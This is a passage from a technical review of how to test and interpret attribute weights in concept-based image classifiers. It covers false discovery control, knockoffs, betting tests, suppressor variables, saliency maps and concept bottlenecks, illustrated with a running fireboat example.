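| Gap required (photographs) | Irrelevant attributes selected, of 500 | Genuine attributes selected, of 50 | False share of the selection |
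|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5 | 42 | 23% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 30 | 6% |
| 11 | 0.03 | 8 | under 1% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of tests. Here it requires a gap of 11, which makes even one false selection unlikely but misses 42 of the 50 genuine attributes.

A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) proposed using it to search a network for meaningful attributes. The procedure sorts the J p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with a threshold of jα/J, where α is the permitted rate. It then selects every attribute up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. With 550 attributes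 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00018 for the smallest p-value and 0.0055 for the 30th. In the example above, the procedure would usually give a gap of 8.

*Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) points out that a false discovery rate is an average over the selection, so when the rate is 10%, individual attributes can be much more likely than that to be false. If sea is the weakest of 30 selected attributes, it could easily have a 50% chance of being false, while the strongest have almost none. Someone who cares about sea in particular needs an error estimate for that attribute alone.

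### Knockoffs

Correlated attributes cause trouble for these simple tests. If clouds tend to accompany sea, clouds will go with fireboats too, even if they add nothing once we know about the sea. The knockoff method tests whether an attribute adds something, by making it compete with a fake copy of itself. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) gives the hypothesis under test as

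X_j ⊥ Y | X_−j

This means that attribute j gives no additional information about the category Y once all the other attributes are known. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023), Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues applied the method to images in five steps.

1. **Split the images.** One part trains the network that computes the attribute scores, and the other part is for testing.
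2. **Make the copies.** A generator produces a knockoff for each of the p attribute scores without using the category labels. Swapping any scores with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the fake sea score has to correlate with hull just as the real one does.
3. **Fit one model to everything.** A linear model predicts the category from all 2p scores, with a penalty that pushes useless weights to zero.
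4. **Compare each attribute with its copy.** If b_j is the weight of the real score and b_(j+p) the weight of its knockoff, the result is W_j = |b_j| − |b_(j+p)|.
5. **Choose the threshold.** For a permitted false discovery rate q, the threshold τ is the smallest t > 0 that satisfies

(1 + number of attributes with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of attributes with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

The method selects every attribute with W_j ≥ τ. An attribute that adds nothing is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of attributes that score well below their copies gives an estimate of how many were selected by chance. Suppose 30 attributes score at least 0.2 above their copies and two score at least 0.2 below. The estimated share of false selections is then (1 + 2)/30, or 10%.

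Because of the added 1, the ratio is at least 1 divided by the number of attributes selected, even when there are no losers. With q at 10%, the method therefore selects either at least ten attributes or none. If a category depends on only four attributes, the method may select nothing.

Xu and colleagues first tried knockoffs on artificial categories, which they built from attributes of celebrity faces using weights they chose, so they knew which attributes mattered. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate under the 10% target. Selecting every attribute with a non-zero weight in a penalised linear model mostly failed to do so, and it produced many false positives when the penalty was weak. This is fairly direct evidence against trusting weights without a test.

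On real categories the result was less useful. With standard ways of learning attributes, over 80% of them still passed. The reason lies in the hypothesis. An attribute is unimportant only if its entry in

β = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φY]

is exactly zero, where φ is the list of attribute scores and β holds the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the category. Xu and colleagues explain that training on data leaves almost every score at least slightly related to the category. Given enough images, a test will detect slight relations as well as strong ones. So these attributes passed because of real but possibly tiny correlations, and a false discovery guarantee says nothing about size.

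To address this, they add a penalty on the linear weights while the network is still learning its attribute scores, so that the prediction depends on fewer attributes. They tested it by training a network to name handwritten digits in six colours. With standard training, knockoffs selected colour and brightness along with the shape and width of the digit. With the penalty, only shape and width remained of these four. However, the penalty changes the network that computes the scores. Tian and colleagues' bottleneck takes its scores from a fixed CLIP model, so it would need another way to separate weak correlations from strong ones, such as a minimum effect size.

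### Testing by betting

Xu and colleagues test how attributes relate to the correct category, while Teneggi and Sulam (2024) test how attributes relate to a model's predictions in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. The relation to predictions matters if the model may have learned a chance association. Teneggi and Sulam's method doesn't need a bottleneck layer and works for any classifier that acts on an image embedding.

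The test is a series of bets against the hypothesis that the prediction and the attribute are unrelated. The bettor starts with a wealth of K_0 = 1, which changes with each round:

K_t = K_(t−1) · (1 + v_t κ_t)

Here v_t is the fraction of wealth bet and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the hypothesis is true, the average payoff is zero and the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At α = 0.05, the researcher rejects the hypothesis once wealth reaches 20. A bettor who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round and wins every round in full reaches 20 in 14 rounds. Strong relations end the test early, so attributes can also be ranked by their stopping times.

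The bettor wins by telling real data from fakes, and the choice of fakes determines what the test measures.

- **Marginal importance** is any relation between the attribute and the prediction. The fakes come from swapping, so that one photograph's sea score goes with another photograph's prediction.
- **Conditional importance** is a relation that remains when the other attributes are known. The fake keeps the photograph's prediction and its other scores, and draws a new sea score from the values that usually accompany those other scores.

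Teneggi and Sulam give the example of a stick, which may be important for the prediction "dog" when considered alone but add nothing once the tail and paws are known.

Testing m attributes at once requires higher thresholds. The first attribute must reach a wealth of m/α, the second m/(2α), and so on. For 20 attributes at α = 5%, the first two thresholds are 400 and 200. These thresholds keep the false discovery rate below 5% however the tests depend on each other, which is useful for attributes as closely related as sea and lake.

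One experiment used photographs of animals with 20 attributes per species, ten that the species has and ten that it lacks. Each method was scored by comparing its top ten attributes with human annotations, and the scores were averaged over several vision-language models. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Ranking method | Match with annotations (F1) | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal betting test | 0.65 | 0.50 |
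| Conditional betting test | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Size of bottleneck weights | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Ranking attributes by weight did little better than guessing. But the annotations describe animals, and a model may well respond to something the animal lacks, so a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. Agreement between models, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, doesn't have this problem, and the weights came last on that measure too.

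On ten easily separated ImageNet categories, the conditional tests rejected less often than the marginal ones, as we would expect if many attributes overlap. A third version, which applies to a single photograph, showed that "fishing" mattered for the prediction on a picture of an English springer in water, although the attribute may not matter for that breed in general.

Sixteen photographs would be far too few for these tests. In a simulation with coloured digits, the conditional test did not rank the digits correctly even with 100 images. But the tests need only predictions, so a researcher can run them on unlabelled photographs that were not used in training.

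A weakness of the conditional test is that it needs realistic fake scores. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) notes that the guarantee against false alarms is exact only if the fakes come from the correct distribution. If the researcher has to estimate that distribution, the false alarm rate can exceed α by an amount that depends on the estimation error. Some assumption is unavoidable, because a test that keeps the false alarm rate at or below α for every continuous distribution has no power to detect real dependence.

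### Newer tests

*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) bases the bets on a predictor's mistakes. The predictor's error rate is p₁ with the real attribute and p₀ with a fake one. The best bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) after a correct prediction and by p₁/p₀ after a mistake. If the predictor is wrong 10% of the time with the real sea score and 30% with a fake, these factors are 1.29 and 0.33, and wealth that starts at 1 reaches 20 after about 26 images on average. If the sea score adds nothing, the two error rates are equal and wealth stays at 1.

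Conditional tests of single attributes can miss attributes that have near-synonyms. Once the lake score is known, the sea score may add little, and vice versa, so both can fail the test even though water matters. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) addresses this with CUTTIE, a method that arranges the units of a network in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. It first tests the whole tree at level α and moves down a branch only if the group above it passed. A group of |C| out of M units is tested at level α|C|/M, so the test is strictest for single units. The chance of even one false selection stays below α if the individual tests are valid.

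The paper applies CUTTIE to a model that predicts DNA activity in zebrafish embryos. For fireboats, a researcher could use the same approach to test sea, lake and harbour as a group, and report that the group matters even if the photographs can't show which of the three does.

### Association without influence

An attribute can pass all these tests without influencing the model. In all six of Rahman and colleagues' classifiers with real labels, a regression on real images gave blood-vessel structures the largest coefficient. But when the researchers changed the images, strengthening the vessels raised the melanoma output by only 0.29 on average, compared with 2.77 for pigmentation. The regression was not simply wrong, because part of the disagreement arose from strengthening the vessels also weakening other features. Still, its coefficients were a poor guide to how the output would respond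 when an image changed.

In Teneggi and Sulam's tests, the classifier computes its prediction from the image embedding. The sea score comes from the same embedding and is not an input to the classifier. For a linear classifier with weights w, a step of length ε along the direction c of "sea" changes the output by ε(w · c), which is zero if w and c are at right angles. Teneggi and Sulam prove that the prediction and the sea score can still be statistically dependent in that case, because the embeddings of real photographs vary more in some directions than in others. For example, photographs with more sea may also have more hulls, and the classifier may respond to the hulls. A conditional test can rule out this explanation for hulls if "hull" is on the list of attributes and has an accurate score, but not for anything missing from the list.

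## High weights on attributes that say nothing about the category

More photographs remove chance correlations, but a model trained on unlimited photographs, with as few errors as the data allow, can still give its largest weight to an attribute that is equally common in every category. Sometimes the attribute helps to remove noise from another score. In other cases, many different sets of weights give the same predictions, and the fitting procedure happens to arrive at one that gives the attribute a large weight.

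### A weight that cancels noise

The best-known example comes from neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing. Many have taken a large weight on a recording channel as a sign that the channel picks up the relevant activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who trusted such weights could cut the wrong tissue. They built a two-channel example that works equally well, with the same numbers, for attribute scores.

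Suppose a model tells fireboats from fire engines using two scores, one for hull and one for glare (sunlight reflected into the lens). The hull score averages 1.5 for fireboats and −1.5 for fire engines. The glare score averages 0 for both, so glare alone is useless. Within each category, the scores have this covariance matrix:

Σ = [ 1.02, −0.30 ; −0.30, 0.15 ]

The hull score has a variance of 1.02 and the glare score a variance of 0.15. Their covariance of −0.30 means the hull score tends to be low when glare is high, as we would expect if glare washes out the hull. On average, each extra unit of glare lowers the hull score by 0.30/0.15 = 2.

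If the scores follow bell curves with the same covariance in both categories, the weights that give the fewest errors are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = Σ⁻¹(3, 0) ∝ (1, 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average scores of the two categories. Glare gets twice the weight of hull. To see why, take a fireboat with a glare score of 0.8. The glare takes 1.6 off its hull score, which falls from 1.5 to −0.1, and a model that used only the hull score would call it a fire engine. Adding twice the glare score brings the total back to 1.5. Over all photographs, the hull score alone gives the right answer 93.1% of the time, and the two scores together 99.0%.

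In Haufe and colleagues' sample, the second channel had a correlation of 0.04 with the class. This is sampling error, since the true correlation is zero. More data would bring the correlation closer to zero and the weights closer to (1, 2).

Statisticians call a variable like glare a suppressor because it is unrelated to the category but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. The term dates from 1941, and Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that later definitions partly contradict each other. Their example is a blood test for diabetes on a patient who ate breakfast despite being told not to. In a simplified formula, diabetes adds 40 to the glucose reading and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. A healthy patient who ate 100 grams therefore gets the same reading, on average, as a diabetic who ate nothing. A good model has to subtract the effect of breakfast,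 so a large breakfast counts against diabetes even though one breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient has the disease.

Lighting is a plausible suppressor in photographs, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) mentions lighting conditions in the background as a possible example. It is an open question how often suppressors get heavy weights in models built on CLIP.

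The tests in the previous section only partly protect against this problem. With enough photographs, glare passes a permutation test, because a model fitted to shuffled labels gives it almost no weight. It also passes the knockoff test, because it adds information once we know the hull score. A photograph with a low hull score may still show a boat if the glare is strong. Only a test of glare on its own, such as Teneggi and Sulam's marginal test, would find no link between glare and the category.

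Adding glare to a scene does not change this model's output on average. Each added unit of glare lowers the hull score by 2 and raises the weighted glare score by 2. The high weight on glare makes the model robust to it, and setting that weight to zero would raise the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%.

A suppressor can still cause errors under a distribution shift. Suppose a better image encoder produces hull scores that glare no longer affects, but the model keeps its old weights. The model still corrects for glare when the scores no longer need it, and its error rate goes back up to 6.9%, compared with 1.0% for the hull score alone.

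### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the weights and the data. For a model with a single output, it is

a = Σₓ w

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the scores over all photographs, with both categories together. The difference between the categories adds 1.5² to the variance of the hull score, which becomes 3.27, and leaves the other entries unchanged. So

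a = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

Rescaled, this is (1, 0), which assigns all the credit to hull and none to glare. Each entry of a is the covariance between one score and the model's output. Haufe and colleagues call a the activation pattern and w the extraction filter. The filter specifies how to compute the output from the scores, and the pattern describes which scores rise and fall with the output.

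They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor partly overlapped with a weak signal. The classifiers' weights correlated with the signal's true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test.

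But the corrected pattern is no better than the weights at showing which attributes a model relies on. If hulls and sea tend to appear together, the pattern assigns importance to sea even when the model uses only the hull score, just as association-based explanations assigned importance to body mass index in Chen and colleagues' health records. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each score and the category, which a researcher could compute without any model. The correction also can't distinguish a natural correlation from one that careless data collection created. Haufe and colleagues say that no analysis of the data alone can do this.

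The weight and the correlation are more useful together. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point to earlier work that sorts variables by combining a model of all the variables with tests of each one separately. Applied to attributes, with invented examples, the sorting looks like this:

| | Goes with the category | Does not go with the category |
|---|---|---|
| **Large weight** | Informative and in use (hull, perhaps sea) | Suppressor (glare) |
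| **Weight near zero** | Informative but redundant (lake, if sea already has the weight) | Irrelevant (a date stamp) |

Sea is almost certainly correlated with fireboats in ordinary photographs, so it isn't a pure suppressor. But part of its weight could come from cancelling noise, for instance if bright water disturbs the hull score as glare does. We can't tell from the table how much of the weight comes from the correlation and how much from cancelling noise.

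Martin and Haufe point out that testing one attribute at a time can also miss attributes that are informative only in combination. Suppose a signal means "danger" when exactly one of two lamps is lit. Neither lamp alone correlates with danger, so both would fail a test of single attributes, yet together they determine it completely. A deeper network could learn this rule, but a linear bottleneck could not.

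Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that sets the other variables by intervention rather than observing them. In the breakfast example, it gives carbohydrates no credit. But it requires a causal diagram, and nobody has one for hundreds of attributes of photographs.

### Different weights, same predictions

A second cause of heavy weights on uninformative attributes is that different weights can give the same predictions. In the bottleneck model, the weights W and the attributes' text embeddings E affect the predictions only through their product, WE. If the list has more attributes than the embedding has numbers, infinitely many different W give the same product. Common versions of CLIP use embeddings of 512 numbers, so with 1,000 attributes, a category's weights can change in at least 488 independent directions without changing a prediction on any image.

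A small case has embeddings of two numbers and three attributes, whose text vectors are invented:

- hull = (1, 0)
- mast = (0, 1)
- harbour = (1, 1)/√2

Harbour lies exactly between the other two, so its score is always the sum of their scores divided by √2. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −√2) to the weights therefore does not change the total. All of the following sets of weights give a total of 1.4 for an image with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and their totals are also equal for every other image.

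| Weight on hull | Weight on mast | Weight on harbour | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.41 | 10 | 5.41 |

The first row gives weight to the boat and none to the harbour, while the third does the reverse. In the last row, the harbour has a negative weight. These rows all describe the same model, so neither more photographs nor a closer study of its predictions can help us choose between them.

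Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers add to the training loss, determines which row training produces. A penalty on the sum of squares selects the second row, which spreads the weight over all three attributes. A penalty on the sum of absolute values selects the third row, which puts all the weight on harbour, leaving none on hull. Researchers often choose this penalty because it leaves a short, readable list of attributes, but here the list would contain only harbour, an attribute of the surroundings.

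Without a penalty, the final weights depend on their starting values. Plain gradient descent on a linear layer never moves the weights along (1, 1, −√2), because moving them that way doesn't change the loss. The component of the starting weights in that direction therefore stays the same, however many photographs the model trains on.

The pattern correction solves this problem. It depends only on how each score covaries with the output, and all four rows have the same output, so they get the same pattern. If the two embedding numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that pattern is (1, 1, 1.41). Harbour still has the highest value, but now because its score rises and falls with the model's output.

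If a list has fewer attributes than the embedding has numbers, there is usually only one best set of weights. Even then, the weight can be split among near-synonyms in many ways that are almost equivalent.

Regularisation doesn't remove suppressors either. In the glare example, adding a penalty of 0.15 on the squared weights to a least-squares fit changes the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 1). Glare still has as much weight as hull, and accuracy falls from 99.0% to 97.7%. The corrected pattern also becomes slightly wrong, with −0.15 for glare and 2.97 for hull. Haufe and colleagues recommend regularisation when data are scarce, because it can improve predictions, but not for making weights easier to interpret.

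### How high suppressors rank

An example built to show a problem is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) addressed this objection in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*. They took real recordings of a resting epilepsy patient from 38 usable electrodes and divided them into 116 trials of two made-up conditions. They added an artificial signal to the trials of one condition, varying its strength and the number of electrodes that received it. Then they trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked whether electrodes without the signal ranked high.

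Electrodes without the signal seldom reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and spread over many electrodes. False positives appeared when the signal was weak and disappeared when it was strong. Testing each electrode separately was not a reliable alternative because it produced false positives when the signal was strong.

This is good evidence that the heaviest weights are often informative. But it comes from one patient, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlation of noise between electrodes, which creates suppressors. They also say it is hard to know which of their conditions a real problem resembles. Attribute scores may well be a difficult case, since they all come from the same embedding and many of the attributes have related names.

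Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reject the idea that looking only at the top of the ranking solves the problem. They worked out the best weights for a general two-variable case:

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the informative variable and the suppressor, and s₁ and s₂ measure how much that noise and the suppressor vary. The ratio doesn't depend on the strength of the signal. In the glare example, the best weights would still be (1, 2) if the hull score averaged 4.5 for fireboats and −4.5 for fire engines.

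The suppressor, glare, ranks high partly because of its units, since its weight of 2 applies to a score that varies little. Rescaling both scores to the same overall spread changes the weights to 1.81 for hull and 0.77 for glare. When only one score is informative, rescaling always ranks the suppressor second, and the gap between the two weights grows as the signal gets stronger.

This no longer holds when there are several informative scores. Suppose glare lowers the scores for hull, cabin, mast and water cannon in the same way, and the rest of their noise is independent. The best model has to add the glare back once for each of these scores, so the weight on glare is 8 and the weight on each part is 1. After rescaling, the weights are 3.10 for glare and 1.81 for each part of the boat. A disturbance that affects the whole picture can therefore get a higher weight than every part of the object.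 If the signal is three times as strong, each part has a weight of 4.61 and again ranks above glare, which fits what Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda found.

Wilming and colleagues also derived the results of popular explanation methods for their two-variable case. Most methods assign the suppressor some importance, including the model's gradient, LIME, SHAP, and permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model gets when someone shuffles one variable. The activation pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the data assign it none. As with Chen and colleagues' two kinds of explanation, whether assigning it importance is an error depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data. The model does use the glare score, even though glare doesn't go with fireboats.

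### A correction for nonlinear models

The pattern correction needs a set of weights, but a deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Researchers often explain such networks with importance maps, which score each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributes to the prediction. Suppressors can receive high scores in these maps too.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the correction to this case. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a simple linear model that imitates the network around the image in question. It then takes training images, gives more influence to those close to that image, and computes how each feature varies with the linear model's output ỹ:

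a = Cov(features, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the result stable when there are few similar images. This is the earlier correction applied to one neighbourhood at a time.

An attribute can receive a high weight even if it carries no information about the category. In one example, the three measurements are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is a disturbance and the category depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which uses x₃ to remove d from both factors. Three standard methods gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

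The size of the neighbourhood matters more than this example suggests. In a very small neighbourhood, the usual correlations between features almost disappear, so the formula returns roughly the original weights. In a large one, a linear model may approximate the network poorly. The user has to find a size that avoids both problems.

On artificial images of block shapes in noise, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods in both nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, two simple edge filters, which don't use the network, did as well or better. The filters lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear.

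Gjølbye and colleagues warn that the method may fail on natural photographs because it assumes that the same position means the same thing in different images. A brain scan always has the skull in about the same place, but a fireboat can be anywhere in the frame. Attribute scores avoid this problem because the sea score is the same entry in every image's list. The method may therefore suit nonlinear models built on such scores.

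### Importance maps and things that stand out

A researcher who finds a high weight on "sea" may look for confirmation in an importance map. If the map highlights the water, it seems to confirm that the classifier relies on it. Importance maps earned part of their reputation when one highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, revealing that the classifier used the watermark as a shortcut.

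Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran an early controlled test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding marks such as a hospital tag to one category. They also trained normal networks and confirmed that adding the mark rarely changed those networks' answers. The normal networks' importance maps still highlighted the tag. These maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map of the tag alone, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept defined by example images, gave fewer false alarms.

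Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious marks did not clearly reject the faulty networks, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown TCAV explanations clearly rejected them.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each of three kinds of mark, they trained 100 networks with a planted mark and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to use the importance maps to tell the two groups apart. On networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method helps only someone who can train many networks with and without the suspected shortcut, and it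 was tested on images of simple computer-generated shapes.

Clark and colleagues have since separated the possible reasons for high importance. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a translucent watermark in three training sets:

- **Informative:** the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Uninformative:** it is on half of each.
- **Absent:** it is on none.

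They trained 25 networks on each kind of training set, tested them on the same photographs with and without the watermark, and used five methods to make importance maps. The watermark's area had about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about average importance when it was absent. This was true for all three kinds of network, including those trained on images without watermarks.

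The presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. Training explained more (8% to 31%) when Clark and colleagues compared all three kinds of network, but mainly because importance was highest in networks that had never seen the watermark. A user looking for shortcuts would therefore have suspected these networks most, even though they could not have learned to use the watermark.

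The maps resembled the output of an edge filter. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The networks classified about as well as before, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without the watermark. Those methods apparently depended largely on the size of the numbers in the image. For the fireboat, bright water with sharp reflections could be given importance whether or not the network uses it.

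These results cover one type of network, with the explanation methods at their default settings. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports somewhat better results for maps averaged over many images. It compared networks trained on different shares of watermarked images to tell horses from zebras. The watermark's importance rank had begun to level off by a share of 25%, where the shortcut had changed accuracy by only 3.6%. So average maps may reveal a shortcut early, if there are other networks to compare them with. The method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the maps of the network under test with those of a network trained on balanced data.

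Clark and colleagues' networks differed clearly in how well they told dogs from cats. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
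| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, and their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The test sets contain the same photographs and differ only in their watermarks, so the watermark must have caused the drop. The score fell less on photographs without watermarks, probably because a missing watermark lowers the "dog" score of cats and dogs alike and so changes their ranking less. The networks in the second row may have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath, but they did equally well on all three test sets. Clark and colleagues advise against "correcting" such a network, since that could make it worse for no benefit.

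## Whether an attribute score measures what its name says

The fireboat examples so far are based on the assumption that the sea score rises only with the amount of sea in a photograph. But CLIP scores the whole photograph, and sea and boats often appear together in its training images. If a boat in dry dock raises the sea score, a high weight on "sea" may reflect the boat, and flagging that weight as spurious would be a false positive. The opposite error is harder to notice. If open water raises the hull score, a model can rely on water while its list of weights shows only parts of the boat.

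Good accuracy doesn't rule out either error, because a bottleneck can classify well even when its attribute names mean nothing.

### Random words and random directions

An early sign that an attribute score may not measure what its name says came from methods without trained weights. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced DCLIP's attribute descriptions with random words and matched its accuracy. The category's name stays in every text and can account for most of that accuracy.

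A concept bottleneck can't use category names, but Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories with attributes such as "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan". They also got over 85% with terms from Roman law.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used random directions in a network's embedding in place of named attributes, and trained only the final layer. As they added directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, rose towards that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Bottlenecks of the same size with meaningful attributes were only marginally more accurate.

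A small invented case shows why this works. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, a₁ for hull and a₂ for water, and the original classifier uses only a₁. Two arbitrary directions give the scores

c₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

c₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

A final layer with weights 0.6 and 0.8 computes 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ = a₁, which is the original classifier. The names of the two scores don't affect this result. If the scores were named "deck" and "sea", the model would appear to rely mostly on the sea, although it ignores the water completely.

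Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a more general version. Embeddings may contain d numbers but vary in only m independent directions, with m much smaller than d. K random scores then amount to K equations in m unknowns, and if K is at least m, the final layer can solve them. With the m directions in a matrix U and the random ones in P, the list of scores c gives back the embedding:

a = U (PU)⁺ c

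The ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves the equations. The proof assumes that the embeddings lie exactly in a flat subspace. For curved sets, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. The number of directions needed then grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. In their experiments, the error in rebuilding the embeddings fell as they added directions, which fits this account.

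As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues suggest computing the scores with a small nonlinear network, so that the scores and the final layer no longer collapse into one linear layer. Replacing the attribute names with random words then lowers accuracy on the 100 categories by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so even in this design good accuracy is weak evidence that the names fit.

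They also propose a check before training, which measures how evenly an image's scores are spread over its 100 strongest attributes. A perfectly even spread has an entropy of 4.61, and a lower value means a few attributes stand out. Attributes from GPT-3 averaged 3.66, those from Roman law 4.50, and random strings 4.57. The check can weed out a useless list of attributes, but it doesn't show that "sea" scores high because the image contains the sea.

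### Scores checked against known attributes

Checking whether a score measures the attribute it is named after requires images with known attributes. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture. Each image contained one object, to be identified from 36 possible answers. They trained detectors, which compute the attribute scores, on several kinds of images and labels. They then classified the objects in two ways, once with a head (final layer) trained on the scores and once by applying the correct rule to the scores, so that "red", "striped" and "square" give a red striped square.

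| What the detectors learned from | Attribute accuracy (%) | Task accuracy with a trained head (%) | Task accuracy with the correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the attribute | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the attribute | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns from a different domain | 77 | 100 | 21 |
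| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained heads were almost perfect in every row, because a head can learn to use any consistent code, whatever the attributes are called. The correct rule works only if each score measures the attribute it is named after. With detectors that learned "striped" from abstract patterns, the rule was right 21% of the time. With labels from Grounding DINO, a network that detects objects matching a text description, it was right 4% of the time, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

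Attribute accuracy is also a poor guide to whether detectors support the correct rule. Detectors with 70% accuracy supported it almost perfectly, while others with 85% were nearly useless. The directions of the 70% detectors closely matched the true ones (cosine similarity 0.97), so probably only the cutoff between "present" and "absent" was off. In the 85% case, Grounding DINO often failed to find the attributes in these drawings. A detector that nearly always outputs "absent" can still be right most of the time if most attributes are absent from most images.

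These are drawings on a white background, and Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so the 4% is weak evidence of how well it would find the sea. The same problem can arise when a detector learns "sea" from sunny beach photographs and is then applied to harbours at night. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the gap between two domains by training a simple classifier to tell their images apart. If its error rate is ε, the gap is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The gap's correlation with the detectors' loss of accuracy on new images was over 0.9 for the drawings and over 0.85 for photographs of birds. Measuring the gap doesn't require attribute labels for the new images, so it is practical for photographs of fireboats.

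### Why some labelling errors cancel

The detectors trained with 25% of labels wrong at random did far better than those trained on labels from CLIP or Grounding DINO. Labeling mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern in the images than when they are random.

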